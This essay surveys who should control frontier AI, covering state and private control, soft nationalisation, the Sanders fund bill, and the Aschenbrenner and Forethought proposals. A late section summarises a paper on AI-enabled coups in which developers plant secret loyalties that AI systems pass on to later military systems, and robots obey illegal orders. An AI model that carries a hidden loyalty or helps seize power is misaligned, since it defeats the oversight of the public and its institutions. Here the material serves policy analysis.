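# Government control of advanced AI and the risk of bad political compromises

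## What government control of an AI system can mean

Government control of advanced AI is the power of public officials to decide whether companies may build and release the most capable AI systems, and on what terms. Specialists use the term frontier AI for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of private firms develop these models, including the leading American developers OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) noted that no national government ran a frontier project, at least in public view. Governments still have strong reasons to want a say. A model that writes software for a bank may also find weaknesses in another country's networks, and several firms aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people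 at nearly all cognitive work.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues for starting with decision rights: who holds the system, who may release it, who gets access and who has the last word. That seems right, though arguments about government control often start with ownership and ask whether the state will seize the companies. Owning shares in a company doesn't necessarily give a state any control, and a state can stop a product overnight without owning any shares.

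### Three decisions, and who might make them

Someone has to decide whether to build a system, whether to release it, and to whom. In 2026, for example, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.

The rules for how customers may use a system are a separate matter, and they were the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic was willing to support lawful national-security work but ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected to a supplier setting such limits.

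Government control can also extend to what the developer trains the system to do, including which requests it refuses and whose instructions take priority. This training is part of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits its developers intend. Training decisions reach further than usage rules, because a usage rule binds only the customer who signed it, while a trained refusal applies wherever the model is used. If a government gets a usage rule changed, the model may still refuse, so disputes about use tend to become disputes about training.

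The state, the developing firm or independent experts could make these decisions. Under state control, government officials make the final decisions, whoever owns the system. Under private control, the firm makes them, subject to general law. Under expert control, specialists insulated from both elections and profit make defined technical decisions under a legal mandate, roughly as many central banks set interest rates. These forms can be combined. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers, without endorsing, an AGI project under direct US government control. It recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts binding power over key steps such as training new models, which would let the experts stop a project run by the state.

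### From regulation to ownership

Government control ranges from rules that apply to every developer to outright ownership. This order only roughly matches how much say officials have. For example, a passive shareholding gives them less say than an export order they enforce.

Under general regulation, lawmakers or an agency set rules, and the firm makes every decision the rules leave open. The firm answers to the courts if it breaks the rules, and the regulator answers to the legislature for how it applies them. Such control can be very light. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training) and to report the results of certain safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that no company had to run any particular test, even before the order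 was revoked in January 2025.

A government that buys AI can write its requirements into the contract. The government and the firm must both agree to the terms, which cover only the government's own use. Accountability is weak because contracting officials answer to their superiors and to the legislators who fund them, the firm's managers answer to shareholders, and the public may never see the terms. Contracts can still give a government a great deal of power. Bostrom's example is the American defence industry, in which the government typically owns no part of companies such as Lockheed Martin yet controls them more closely than most other private firms. It is the main buyer of their products, issues the security clearances, restricts what they may share with foreigners, and stations its own employees in their facilities. AI developers have many other customers, so buying power alone gives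 the government less control over them.

Under an export or release order, officials decide who may have the model and when, and the firm must comply or go to court. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, reported that in the summer of 2026 the government lifted export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models after negotiations with the company, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of partners with government approval. Orders and requests differ in who answers for the outcome. An order must come from an official, and a court or a congressional committee can demand the reasons for it, though secrecy may keep those reasons from the public. If the government only makes a request, the choice is formally the firm's, and nobody in government has to defend it.

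Compulsory production orders go further because they can require a firm to act as well as forbid it from acting. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a more drastic use, in which the government takes so much of the available computing power that nobody outside its own project can train a frontier model, but adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to change Anthropic's terms of service. The newsletter writer jhallard says in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that it is still unclear how the act could have applied. The president decides in such a case, and Congress and the courts can hold him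 to account, mostly afterwards.

An equity stake makes the government a part-owner. The directors still make the decisions, and officials have only the say their shares carry, which may be very little. The United States invested $8.9 billion in 2025 for about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and took no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March 2026 valuation. Ziady notes that a deal might need an act of Congress, and President Trump has since said only that he "might" take stakes in AI firms.

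The rights attached to a stake can matter more than its size. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points to the special stake in U.S. Steel that the Trump administration used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Part-ownership also makes accountability less clear. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a government cannot credibly be a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless firewalls separate the roles. For example, a regulator that fines the company also lowers the value of the public's shares.

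In a public-private partnership, the government and one or more firms run a project together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one led by the United States with its allies, which would bring frontier training runs together at a single computing cluster and give several parties a say. Bostrom sees a safeguard in corporate projects with close government involvement because the company and the state must both agree, which he calls "a kind of dual veto", whereas a state project needs only the state's agreement. But partnerships blur responsibility, since each partner can blame the other after an accident.

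A centralised project is a single government-led effort that absorbs or replaces competing frontier developers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several routes to a national project (nationalising domestic developers, starting an independent project, forming a partnership) and expects that a successful one would also have to prevent unauthorised development elsewhere. Officials make all the decisions and answer for them to the head of government and the legislature, but secrecy can make this accountability meaningless. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, and that Harry Truman did not know of it while he was vice-president. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) says that competing developers have to sell access to their systems and have reason to expose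 one another's malpractice. A lone project would offer outside access and internal checks only if its leaders chose to, and they could later withdraw both.

Total nationalisation means the state takes ownership of a developer. State appointees then control how its systems are built, trained and used, and the government answers to voters for the results. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) recommends nationalising the two companies if they fail financially and converting them into national laboratories under democratic control. No other form gives the state more control over a single company, but nationalising one developer leaves its rivals in private hands, which a centralised project would not.

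### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation, as defined in 2024, means that a government uses many policy levers to increase its control over an industry's direction and uses without taking full ownership. These levers include inspections, security clearances, approval of training runs, board seats and minority shareholdings. The 2024 account was a forecast and took no position on whether such control would be good. It argued that seizing the big technology companies was impractical because they were too large and their AI work was too entangled with the rest of their business. The government could meet its security aims more cheaply by adding levers as its concerns grew. The definition is loose at the lower end, as the researchers acknowledged when readers pressed them, because it includes routine oversight and ordinary contracts, and few people would call a bank nationalised because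 it is regulated.

Later writers use "soft nationalisation" in different senses. The Cairo Review stays close to the 2024 sense and considers soft nationalisation already under way in the United States. It expects government involvement to escalate in stages, from reporting and model testing, to government permission for some deployments, to the integration of private developers into classified and military work. R Street applies the term to equity stakes and wealth-sharing "partnerships". By that definition, a passive 5% stake counts even though it might give officials no say in any decision, while an order that blocks a release does not. Kalash just says "nationalisation", which on his account begins with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes, and so has already begun. The 2024 sense is the most useful of these because it is based on control, whatever the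 means. In that sense, the state gains growing control of private developers through contracts, orders, equity stakes and threats, without taking ownership.

Countries favour different means of control. The United States began with little supervision of its AI firms and is adding more under pressure, through procurement, export controls and improvised requests. China has less need to take over companies because it already has party channels, cybersecurity reviews, model registration, state purchasing and control over the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and warns that Beijing could steer so heavily that the best researchers leave. The European Union relies more on general law. Its AI Act prohibits certain uses, and its new Product Liability Directive makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable without proof of fault. Public money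 also funds computing centres there. India gives domestic developers funding and computing power through its IndiaAI Mission, and Kalash reports that it may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. In the Gulf states, sovereign wealth funds supply the capital, which gives the state an investor's influence from the start.

### Questions of value and technical questions

Whoever holds these powers will have to decide how much risk to accept and for whose benefit, and judge whether safeguards work. The first is a question of value that technical expertise gives nobody a special right to answer, while the second is a technical question that a vote cannot settle.

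The two are hard to separate in a real release decision. Anthropic had judged Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model for the general public, ready for release. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud-computing business reportedly alerted US officials in mid-2026 to a possible jailbreak, or way around the model's safeguards. The government then temporarily restricted access to the model without giving evidence or specifics. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

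Much of the dispute was technical: whether the method worked, how often, what it let a user do, and whether the firm could fix it. Anthropic said the problem was limited, which other testers could check. It also said the problem did not justify the restrictions, but no test can settle that, because it is a judgement that weighs the remaining danger against the loss to people who would have used the model. Since the government gave no evidence, outsiders could not tell whether officials disputed Anthropic's facts or tolerated less risk.

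Better evidence would have narrowed the disagreement but probably not ended it. Suppose all the testers agree that a safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get help with a cyberattack. If people make a million attempts, a thousand succeed. Whether the safeguard "works" depends on how much harm each success does, which is also a factual question, and on how much harm the decision-maker will accept for the sake of the model's benefits. Setting any pass mark for a safeguard involves that second judgment.

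This mixing also lets both sides hide their motives. An official can present a grudge against a firm as doubt about a safeguard, and a firm in a hurry to sell can present its willingness to take risks as an engineering result. It is hard for officials to catch the firm doing this because, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* observes, the leading developers understand the technology better than the regulators do.

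The central worry is that officials and firms will bargain over technical questions as they do over values, and will settle whether a safeguard is good enough by what each side will concede. The resulting deal could serve their shared aims worse than either the government's complete plan or the firm's.

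## The case for state control

People who want the state to control advanced AI usually give one or more of four reasons. No firm has a mandate to hold so much power. Private firms can't protect their systems from foreign spies. Competition makes firms cut corners on safety. And the public, whose writing and art was used to train the models, should share in the wealth.

Much of this argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, more than today's models. The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecast that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few more leaps in capability and then a frightening event, such as an AI system helping novices make biological weapons or the discovery of Chinese spies inside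 the leading developers. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, the firms would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He cited early 2020 as a precedent, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to spending more than a tenth of its GDP on it within weeks.

Aschenbrenner did not think this had to mean literal nationalisation. The developers might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud-computing companies. He called his main claim descriptive, but added that if the project is coming anyway, it is better to start early than in a panic. That advice depends on his forecast being right, and in June 2026 policy was still moving the other way. Elizabeth Nolan Brown reports in *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?* that President Trump's new executive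 order on AI expressly disclaimed any compulsory licensing of new models. But the dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not passed, and he expected the government to act late.

### No firm has a mandate

Aschenbrenner bases his argument about legitimacy on a comparison with nuclear weapons. He argues that superintelligence would, at least at first, be the most powerful weapon in the world. Democracies long ago gave elected governments command of the military, so the unelected head of an AI company should not command superintelligence. Aschenbrenner also trusts courts, constitutional limits and generals who refuse illegal orders to restrain the state, because these restraints are old. He says the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test, presumably meaning OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and had him back within days.

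Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the body governing the first project to reach an intelligence explosion could become a world government in practice. A developer has to decide whose instructions its AGI will follow, and someone needs the final say when the written rules are unclear or have to change. By default, that is whoever governs the project. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and progress feeds on itself, so the first project to get there could pull so far ahead that nobody could check it. If a company runs the project, that power would rest with the chief executive, or with a board and some large shareholders whom the chief executive might outwit or ignore. Democratic institutions were at least designed to hold political power. Forethought holds this view weakly. It claims that the scenario makes a government-led project more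 desirable than it would otherwise be, but leaves open whether such a project is best overall.

The argument depends entirely on the premise that an AI developer could gain power comparable to an army's. If progress is slower, or rivals stay close behind the leader, no developer will have that much power, and ordinary law can govern AI firms as it governs banks. Even if the premise is true, Brown replies, "the public" would in practice mean politicians and their appointees, so the average voter would have no more say than before. An elected government has a claim to obedience that a company lacks, but it could use that authority to forbid dangerous work without doing the work itself.

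Forethought also concedes that a government can monitor a company and take it over, but no higher domestic authority can do the same to a government project. The objection about concentrated power starts from this point. Forethought answers that the state would eventually step in whatever anyone planned, and that a project set up in haste would probably leave other countries out.

### Theft by foreign states

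A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, largely contain what its developer knows about building it. Anyone who copies them has the system. Aschenbrenner thinks this is nearly enough on its own to require a government project. If China steals the weights, the American lead vanishes, and American caution becomes worthless too, because China need not be as cautious. He doubts that a private company could hold off a full Chinese espionage effort. Doing so would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physically guarded data centres, some of which he thinks only the state can supply.

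For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year testing how such a project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, special forces operators and researchers at the leading firms. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer in the United States. They add that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies can, so Beijing might learn of a breakthrough before Washington does.

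The evidence for this is uneven. Harris and Harris cite public cases, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and Chinese hackers who sent phishing messages to OpenAI's staff. These cases show that China tries to steal AI secrets and that thefts happen. The claim about every developer comes largely from anonymous interviews in a partly redacted document, and outsiders cannot check it.

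The security argument for state control is strongest where it identifies measures that firms are unwilling or unable to take alone. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company met level 3, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Stopping a determined state takes level 4 or 5. Belfield doubts that firms will reach those levels alone. Staff would have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, and investigators would ask about their finances and drug habits, so a firm that went first would lose recruits to one that didn't. Some measures would also be illegal for a firm acting alone, since an American employer may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it.

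The security argument supports state security, which is much narrower than state control. Officials could impose vetting rules and guard an AI firm's data centres while the firm still decided what to train and release. Harris and Harris themselves list steps the government could take without a national project.

State control would not by itself protect a project from theft or sabotage. Klaus Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. American data centres depend on Chinese components, and Harris and Harris warn that a project built with them could have surveillance and sabotage devices deep inside it. Its electricity use would also make it impossible to hide, so China would know about it and try to disrupt it. Strict vetting would deprive the project of talent, because by their account a large fraction of the frontier researchers in American firms are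 Chinese nationals.

### The race between firms

A firm that stops for another month of testing may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. If its product causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on other people, so the firm has too little reason to take that harm into account. A single government project would have no domestic rival and could "spend some of our lead" on safety, as Aschenbrenner puts it.

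Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might achieve the same thing by making every firm wait if AI develops slowly, but not in an intelligence explosion. He imagines officials with ambiguous alignment measurements who could delay for three months to gain more confidence, but who have new intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Rules written in advance couldn't settle that choice, so someone needs the authority to make it at the time. He isn't confident that a government would decide well, but he thinks startups would do worse.

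A national project ends the race between American firms but not the race between countries. Aschenbrenner wants that second race to continue, and says whoever leads his project has to build AGI and "build it fast". The time saved by merging the firms could then all go toward building AGI sooner, leaving none for safety. Other governments might also respond by racing harder. Harris and Harris expect China to accelerate once it sees an American project, though they doubt it could go much faster than it already is. So a merger leads to more caution only if the merged project has a comfortable lead and its leaders choose to give up some of that lead for safety.

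Belfield proposes securing that lead by bringing in allies. Firms in the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan dominate the stages of chip production between American design and American cloud computing. If they joined, he argues, the project would be well ahead of any rival. Their involvement would also make the project less frightening to China, because an American president could hardly persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack without the plan leaking.

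Belfield ranks a private project, a national project and an allied partnership on seven properties. The private project comes last for legitimacy, security and safety. The national project comes first for security, but last for avoiding hostile rivalry, for peace and for resistance to misuse. The allied partnership comes second for security, last for feasibility and first for everything else. These are one researcher's judgements, and he says he means to contribute to the debate rather than resolve it. The ranking is still useful because it separates the case against private control from the case for a national project, since someone could accept every complaint about the firms and still think a purely American project more dangerous.

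He would start with a pilot that trains one frontier model on a jointly purchased computing cluster. If the pilot went well, the partners would invest more, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership, which would draw in the remaining private and national projects. He rejects outright nationalisation because it would be too expensive if the government paid market prices and too open to legal and political attack if it didn't. The partnership would probably be less equal than its name suggests, since Washington would make the final decisions after consulting the allies, whose main power would be to leave. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, which he admits is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

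### Public benefit

Members of the other tradition, the democratic left, are more interested in who profits. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders argues that developers built their models from the books, songs, code and conversations of generations, mostly without permission or payment. He says the public should share in the wealth a public resource generates, as Alaskans share in their state's oil revenue, and concludes that it should own half of each big AI company.

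Sanders introduced his bill in June 2026. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in their own shares. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion at current valuations, and a 5% annual dividend would pay every American a little over $1,000. Seven commissioners would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Roll Call (2026) reported that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

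The premise about collective knowledge is a decent argument for paying the public but a poor one for control, because Congress could collect any money the companies owe through a tax on profits or through non-voting shares. The premise would also justify paying many people the bill leaves out, since Sanders writes of the knowledge of humanity and many of the people whose work trained the models are not American. To justify the voting shares, he has to rely on the legitimacy argument that a handful of billionaires should not decide everyone's future.

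Sanders's two aims also conflict. He wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the fund that pays the public's dividend grows with the companies. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the state would gain an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. A commission that blocked a risky but profitable release would shrink every household's dividend. Politics already affects the funds Sanders admires. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) notes that Alaska's payouts fluctuate as the state diverts money to its budget, and that Norwegians argue over which companies are ethical enough to invest in.

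In an August 2026 Guardian article, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders also argue for public ownership. Senator Sanders expects the AI companies to create trillions of dollars, but Schneier and Nathan Sanders suspect the companies may be worthless to investors, because frontier models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months, and compete with free models only a few months behind. They argue that the products would still be useful, so the government should take over the companies if they fail. Congress would oversee the research, and the computing would run like a public utility. Researchers would accept pay in line with the civil service or go elsewhere.

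Their premises weaken their case somewhat. If free models are nearly as good, the public loses little when a company collapses. And if the company's best researchers leave over pay, the government may be rescuing only a name and some data centres. Their stronger argument is that a public laboratory could aim at usefulness and openness, and drop the pursuit of AGI, which they consider fanciful and anti-social.

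The journalist Spencer Ackerman would nationalize AI companies without waiting for a market failure. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October 2026, argues that oligarchs cannot be left in control of a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. He replied in November, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get nothing, that the issue is sovereignty, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. His view of the Act seems optimistic, because a power to put government orders first is much weaker than a power to take ownership without payment.

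### Agreement on taking control, and on little else

All of these people might support some law that takes control away from a frontier developer. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) complains that the right calls such interventions national security and the left calls them democracy, while both want shares, board seats and vetoes. This is an opponent's description, but it has some truth. The Trump administration took a stake in Intel by converting federal grants into shares. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans for embracing state ownership after years of calling Democrats socialists.

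Even some of the firms might accept state control. Futurism reported in March 2026 that Altman had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that he didn't know and that it didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, says that OpenAI and Anthropic now talk about government intervention to shift their legal liabilities, for example over copyright, and to steady their finances. Il Foglio points out that neither Altman nor Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used the word "nationalisation" in calling for a larger state role.

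Agreement is easy at this stage because a law can transfer control without settling what the control is for. Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers want a secure American project that beats China. The Harrises also want strong oversight, including protection for whistleblowers, but they accept that only a small group can know the project's secrets. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want open models and no race to AGI. Senator Sanders wants dividends and a public veto. Proposals for compensating the present owners range from Ackerman's, which would pay them nothing, to Belfield's, a partnership in which the firms would keep making profits.

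The two proposals also differ on the role of other countries. Harris and Harris say that America must build, secure and control the technology. Forethought would share votes among a coalition of democracies, with weights fixed in advance so that no member could gain power by increasing its population, including its digital citizens. It would make the arrangement temporary, as governments did with the satellite organisation Intelsat, because it expects people to design a better one with more time and AI's help. Countries outside the coalition would get a share of the benefits and a credible promise that the project would respect their sovereignty. Forethought excludes them from voting partly because the United States would never accept a global vote, and partly because it fears giving formal power to authoritarian states.

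If the coalition won and the government took over a developer, the developer's newest model might give an ambiguous result on a safety test. The security camp would classify the result and weigh a delay against the latest intelligence from China. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would want the result published. Senator Sanders's commissioners could stop the model's release, which would reduce the dividend somewhat, and Forethought's plan would give other governments a vote. The law that transferred control would not specify which of these to do, so whoever held office at the time would decide, and that might be an administration that half the coalition had spent years opposing.

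To prevent that, each group would try to write its own demand into the law before voting for it. The security camp would ask for secrecy, and the left would ask for shares for the public. If both got what they asked for, the public would own half of a company whose work it was not allowed to see.

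## The case for leaving control with private firms

Supporters of private control mostly accept that AI needs laws. They argue that several competing developers, all subject to the same general law, would build better AI and pose less danger than any government-run project. Part of their argument is the old economic case for markets. The rest concerns political power, and that part gets stronger as AI becomes more capable.

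### Competition and favouritism

Writing for the R Street Institute in June 2026, Adam Thierer made the economic case for private control. He describes a market as a discovery process. Nobody knows in advance which designs and products will work, so many firms try different ones and customers choose among the results. A few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms, and an official picking companies to support then would probably have picked others.

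Competition also helps to find errors. Forethought notes that rival developers scrutinise one another, and that they have reason to publish safety research that makes them look responsible and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A company whose AI agent deletes its files will notice and may switch supplier, but it won't notice if the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and it would bear almost none of the harm. So competition should be much better at removing faults that hurt the customer than faults that hurt everyone else.

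Thierer also warns of favouritism. If officials help direct AI companies, they have to decide which ones deserve support, and the companies then put their effort into pleasing officials. His best evidence comes from American aviation. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated airline routes and prices, and in the late 1970s President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to fix it. Kahn had argued years earlier that a commission responsible for an industry comes to confuse the public interest with the interests of its existing companies. He decided that the board could not be fixed and worked with Congress to dismantle it.

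The airlines were private companies, so the example counts against close regulation of private firms as much as against state ownership. An agency that protects airlines from cheaper rivals also has a different job from one that checks whether a product is safe, although incumbents can capture either.

A government with a say in AI companies would also have a say in what their models tell people. Thierer cites Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and a late-night host's remarks on Trump. But Carr could make that threat without the government owning any part of a broadcaster, because broadcasters need licences. An official who licensed AI models could threaten a wholly private developer in the same way. Thierer prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone, which give officials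 fewer favours to hand out.

### One Western project or several

In its 2024 research note, Forethought works through what would change if the Western developers merged into a single AGI project.

A merger would end the race between Western firms, but teams inside the merged project might still compete. Regulation could slow a race between firms without merging them. A merger would also remove the firms' current reasons to outdo one another on safety. Forethought concludes that a merger would reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much.

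The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power might extend the American lead, but China could merge its own developers in response, possibly faster. The American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than the firms it replaced, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as the way to beat China would also find it hard to announce a pause when one would be most useful.

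A single project would have fewer systems to guard against theft and could draw on the best government security. It would also be a more valuable target, so China would probably attack it harder and sooner. Some weak points increase with the number of staff and buildings, and a very large project might have more of them than several smaller ones combined. Forethought expects merging the projects to protect more against less capable thieves than against China. It sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several firms, though its researchers say they aren't experts on this.

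Forethought's main worry is that a merged project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one firm, no competitor able to check its work, and little reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also be closer to the government, since a president has limited time and can get much more involved in one project than in five. Good design might help, such as licensing several companies to adapt the project's models and sell access to them, but Forethought has seen no plan that looks robust enough.

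The paper concludes that centralising is probably bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. The researchers are very unsure of this, though surer that nobody should feel confident that centralising would be good. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if only a single project could achieve good enough security, if regulation failed to slow the separate firms, or if China lacked the chips to respond. Their conclusion also depends heavily on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field think. Someone who put it at 50% could accept most of the comparison and still want a merger, if they thought it would allow even a little more time for safety.

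Forethought also doubts Aschenbrenner's prediction that a merger is coming anyway. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to build, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. A regulator could also limit the leading developer's advantage by making it sell to its rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

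Forethought thinks the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement, several firms or one government project, is larger than the gap between the two. This weakens its note as a defence of the status quo, because a good version with several firms needs well-aimed regulation. But a government that can't regulate five firms properly probably can't run one project properly either.

### Ruling without people who can refuse

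Concentrated power over AI could be worse than concentrated power over most other things. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that even a dictator needs soldiers to follow his orders, civil servants to carry out his policies and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of them can refuse. Soldiers often refuse to join coups, and in 1973 the American attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him.

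AI much more capable than today's could let a head of state seize and keep power with the help of far fewer people. Suppose an army under pressure from a foreign rival replaces soldiers with robots, and the head of state argues that they should obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused. He wouldn't need the whole army, because a small force can succeed when other units stay out of it, as in Dahomey in 1967, when 60 soldiers deposed the president. After a coup with AI, a general strike would achieve little because machines could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could eventually replace his own allies.

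Even without robots, a government that replaced its officials with obedient AI systems could watch and prosecute its opponents on a scale it now lacks the staff for. If most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies, it would also have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, a problem already seen in countries that depend on oil or minerals.

A single national project would make all of this easier. No outsider would know enough to check its systems for secret loyalties, where an AI appears to serve an institution but actually serves one person. The government and the army would depend on one supplier. If there were several developers of similar ability, the state could use one company's systems to monitor another's.

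This is a good argument against concentrating AI, but it only partly supports leaving control with private firms. Davidson and colleagues think secret loyalties are most likely to come from the leaders of AI projects, including chief executives. An executive could have AI systems build a secret loyalty into later systems, which would pass it on until it reached military systems. The number of leading developers may also shrink even without government intervention, as training costs rise and the first firm to automate its research pulls ahead, so private control could eventually leave one person in charge.

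So most of their remedies apply whoever owns the developer. They want outside audits, military purchases from several suppliers, and contracts that give both the company and the government a veto over the most dangerous uses. They would avoid a centralised project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks. Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and scenarios can't show how likely one is. But much historical evidence supports the premise that rulers need other people's cooperation, and the remedies would be worth having even if the risk were small.

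### A company that anyone can buy into

Bostrom describes a form of private control meant to spread power more widely than today's firms do. In his open global investment model, one or more companies develop AGI, investors worldwide can buy shares, and the host country regulates the companies but promises not to seize them. He thinks the present situation is already roughly like this, and offers the model partly as a reason to resist nationalisation.

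His main example is a single American company listed on a stock exchange. Private investors, pension funds and foreign governments could all own shares, including governments the United States considers rivals, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares might carry more votes than others (for example, 1, 10 and 1,000), and the company could reserve those with more votes for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. The US government could still forbid a product, vet staff for spies, or stop development until the company met its safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes, or force foreigners to sell their shares.

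A government might be tempted to break that promise once the company was worth trillions, especially if voters blamed the company for mass unemployment. Bostrom relies mainly on shareholders' self-interest to prevent this. Powerful people in America and abroad would own shares, so they would defend the company's property rights. He also suggests treaties, and spreading data centres across several countries so that a seizure would capture only part of the business. In one version, the American data centres would keep running only while enough foreign governments regularly sent them a coded signal.

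Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than a national project. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American project would exclude the other 95.8%. The Gini index measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. A nationalised project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had equal stakes, and Bostrom estimates global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and it reflects profits more than control, because his 1,000-vote shares could go to the company's founders.

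The model's main attraction is that it needs few new institutions. Company law and property rights already exist, and the present executives and investors would have reason to support it. But it is in tension with other arguments for private control. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several, and in his single-company version the government might obstruct competitors and waive antitrust law. That would remove the competition Thierer values and the rival experts who could check the company's systems. If AI advanced very fast, Bostrom expects that ordinary regulation couldn't keep up, and that officials might have to meet the company constantly or work inside it. The arrangement would then be hard to distinguish from soft nationalisation.

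### Whether firms can hold back

All these arguments depend on firms taking enough care, either by choice or because the law requires it. Anthropic has provided the clearest test of whether they will do so by choice.

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that required stronger safeguards as its models reached more dangerous capabilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

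The policy seems to have done some good. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic is assessing its own policy, but the other firms' policies and the laws are public, and they suggest that firms sometimes compete to look safer.

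On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

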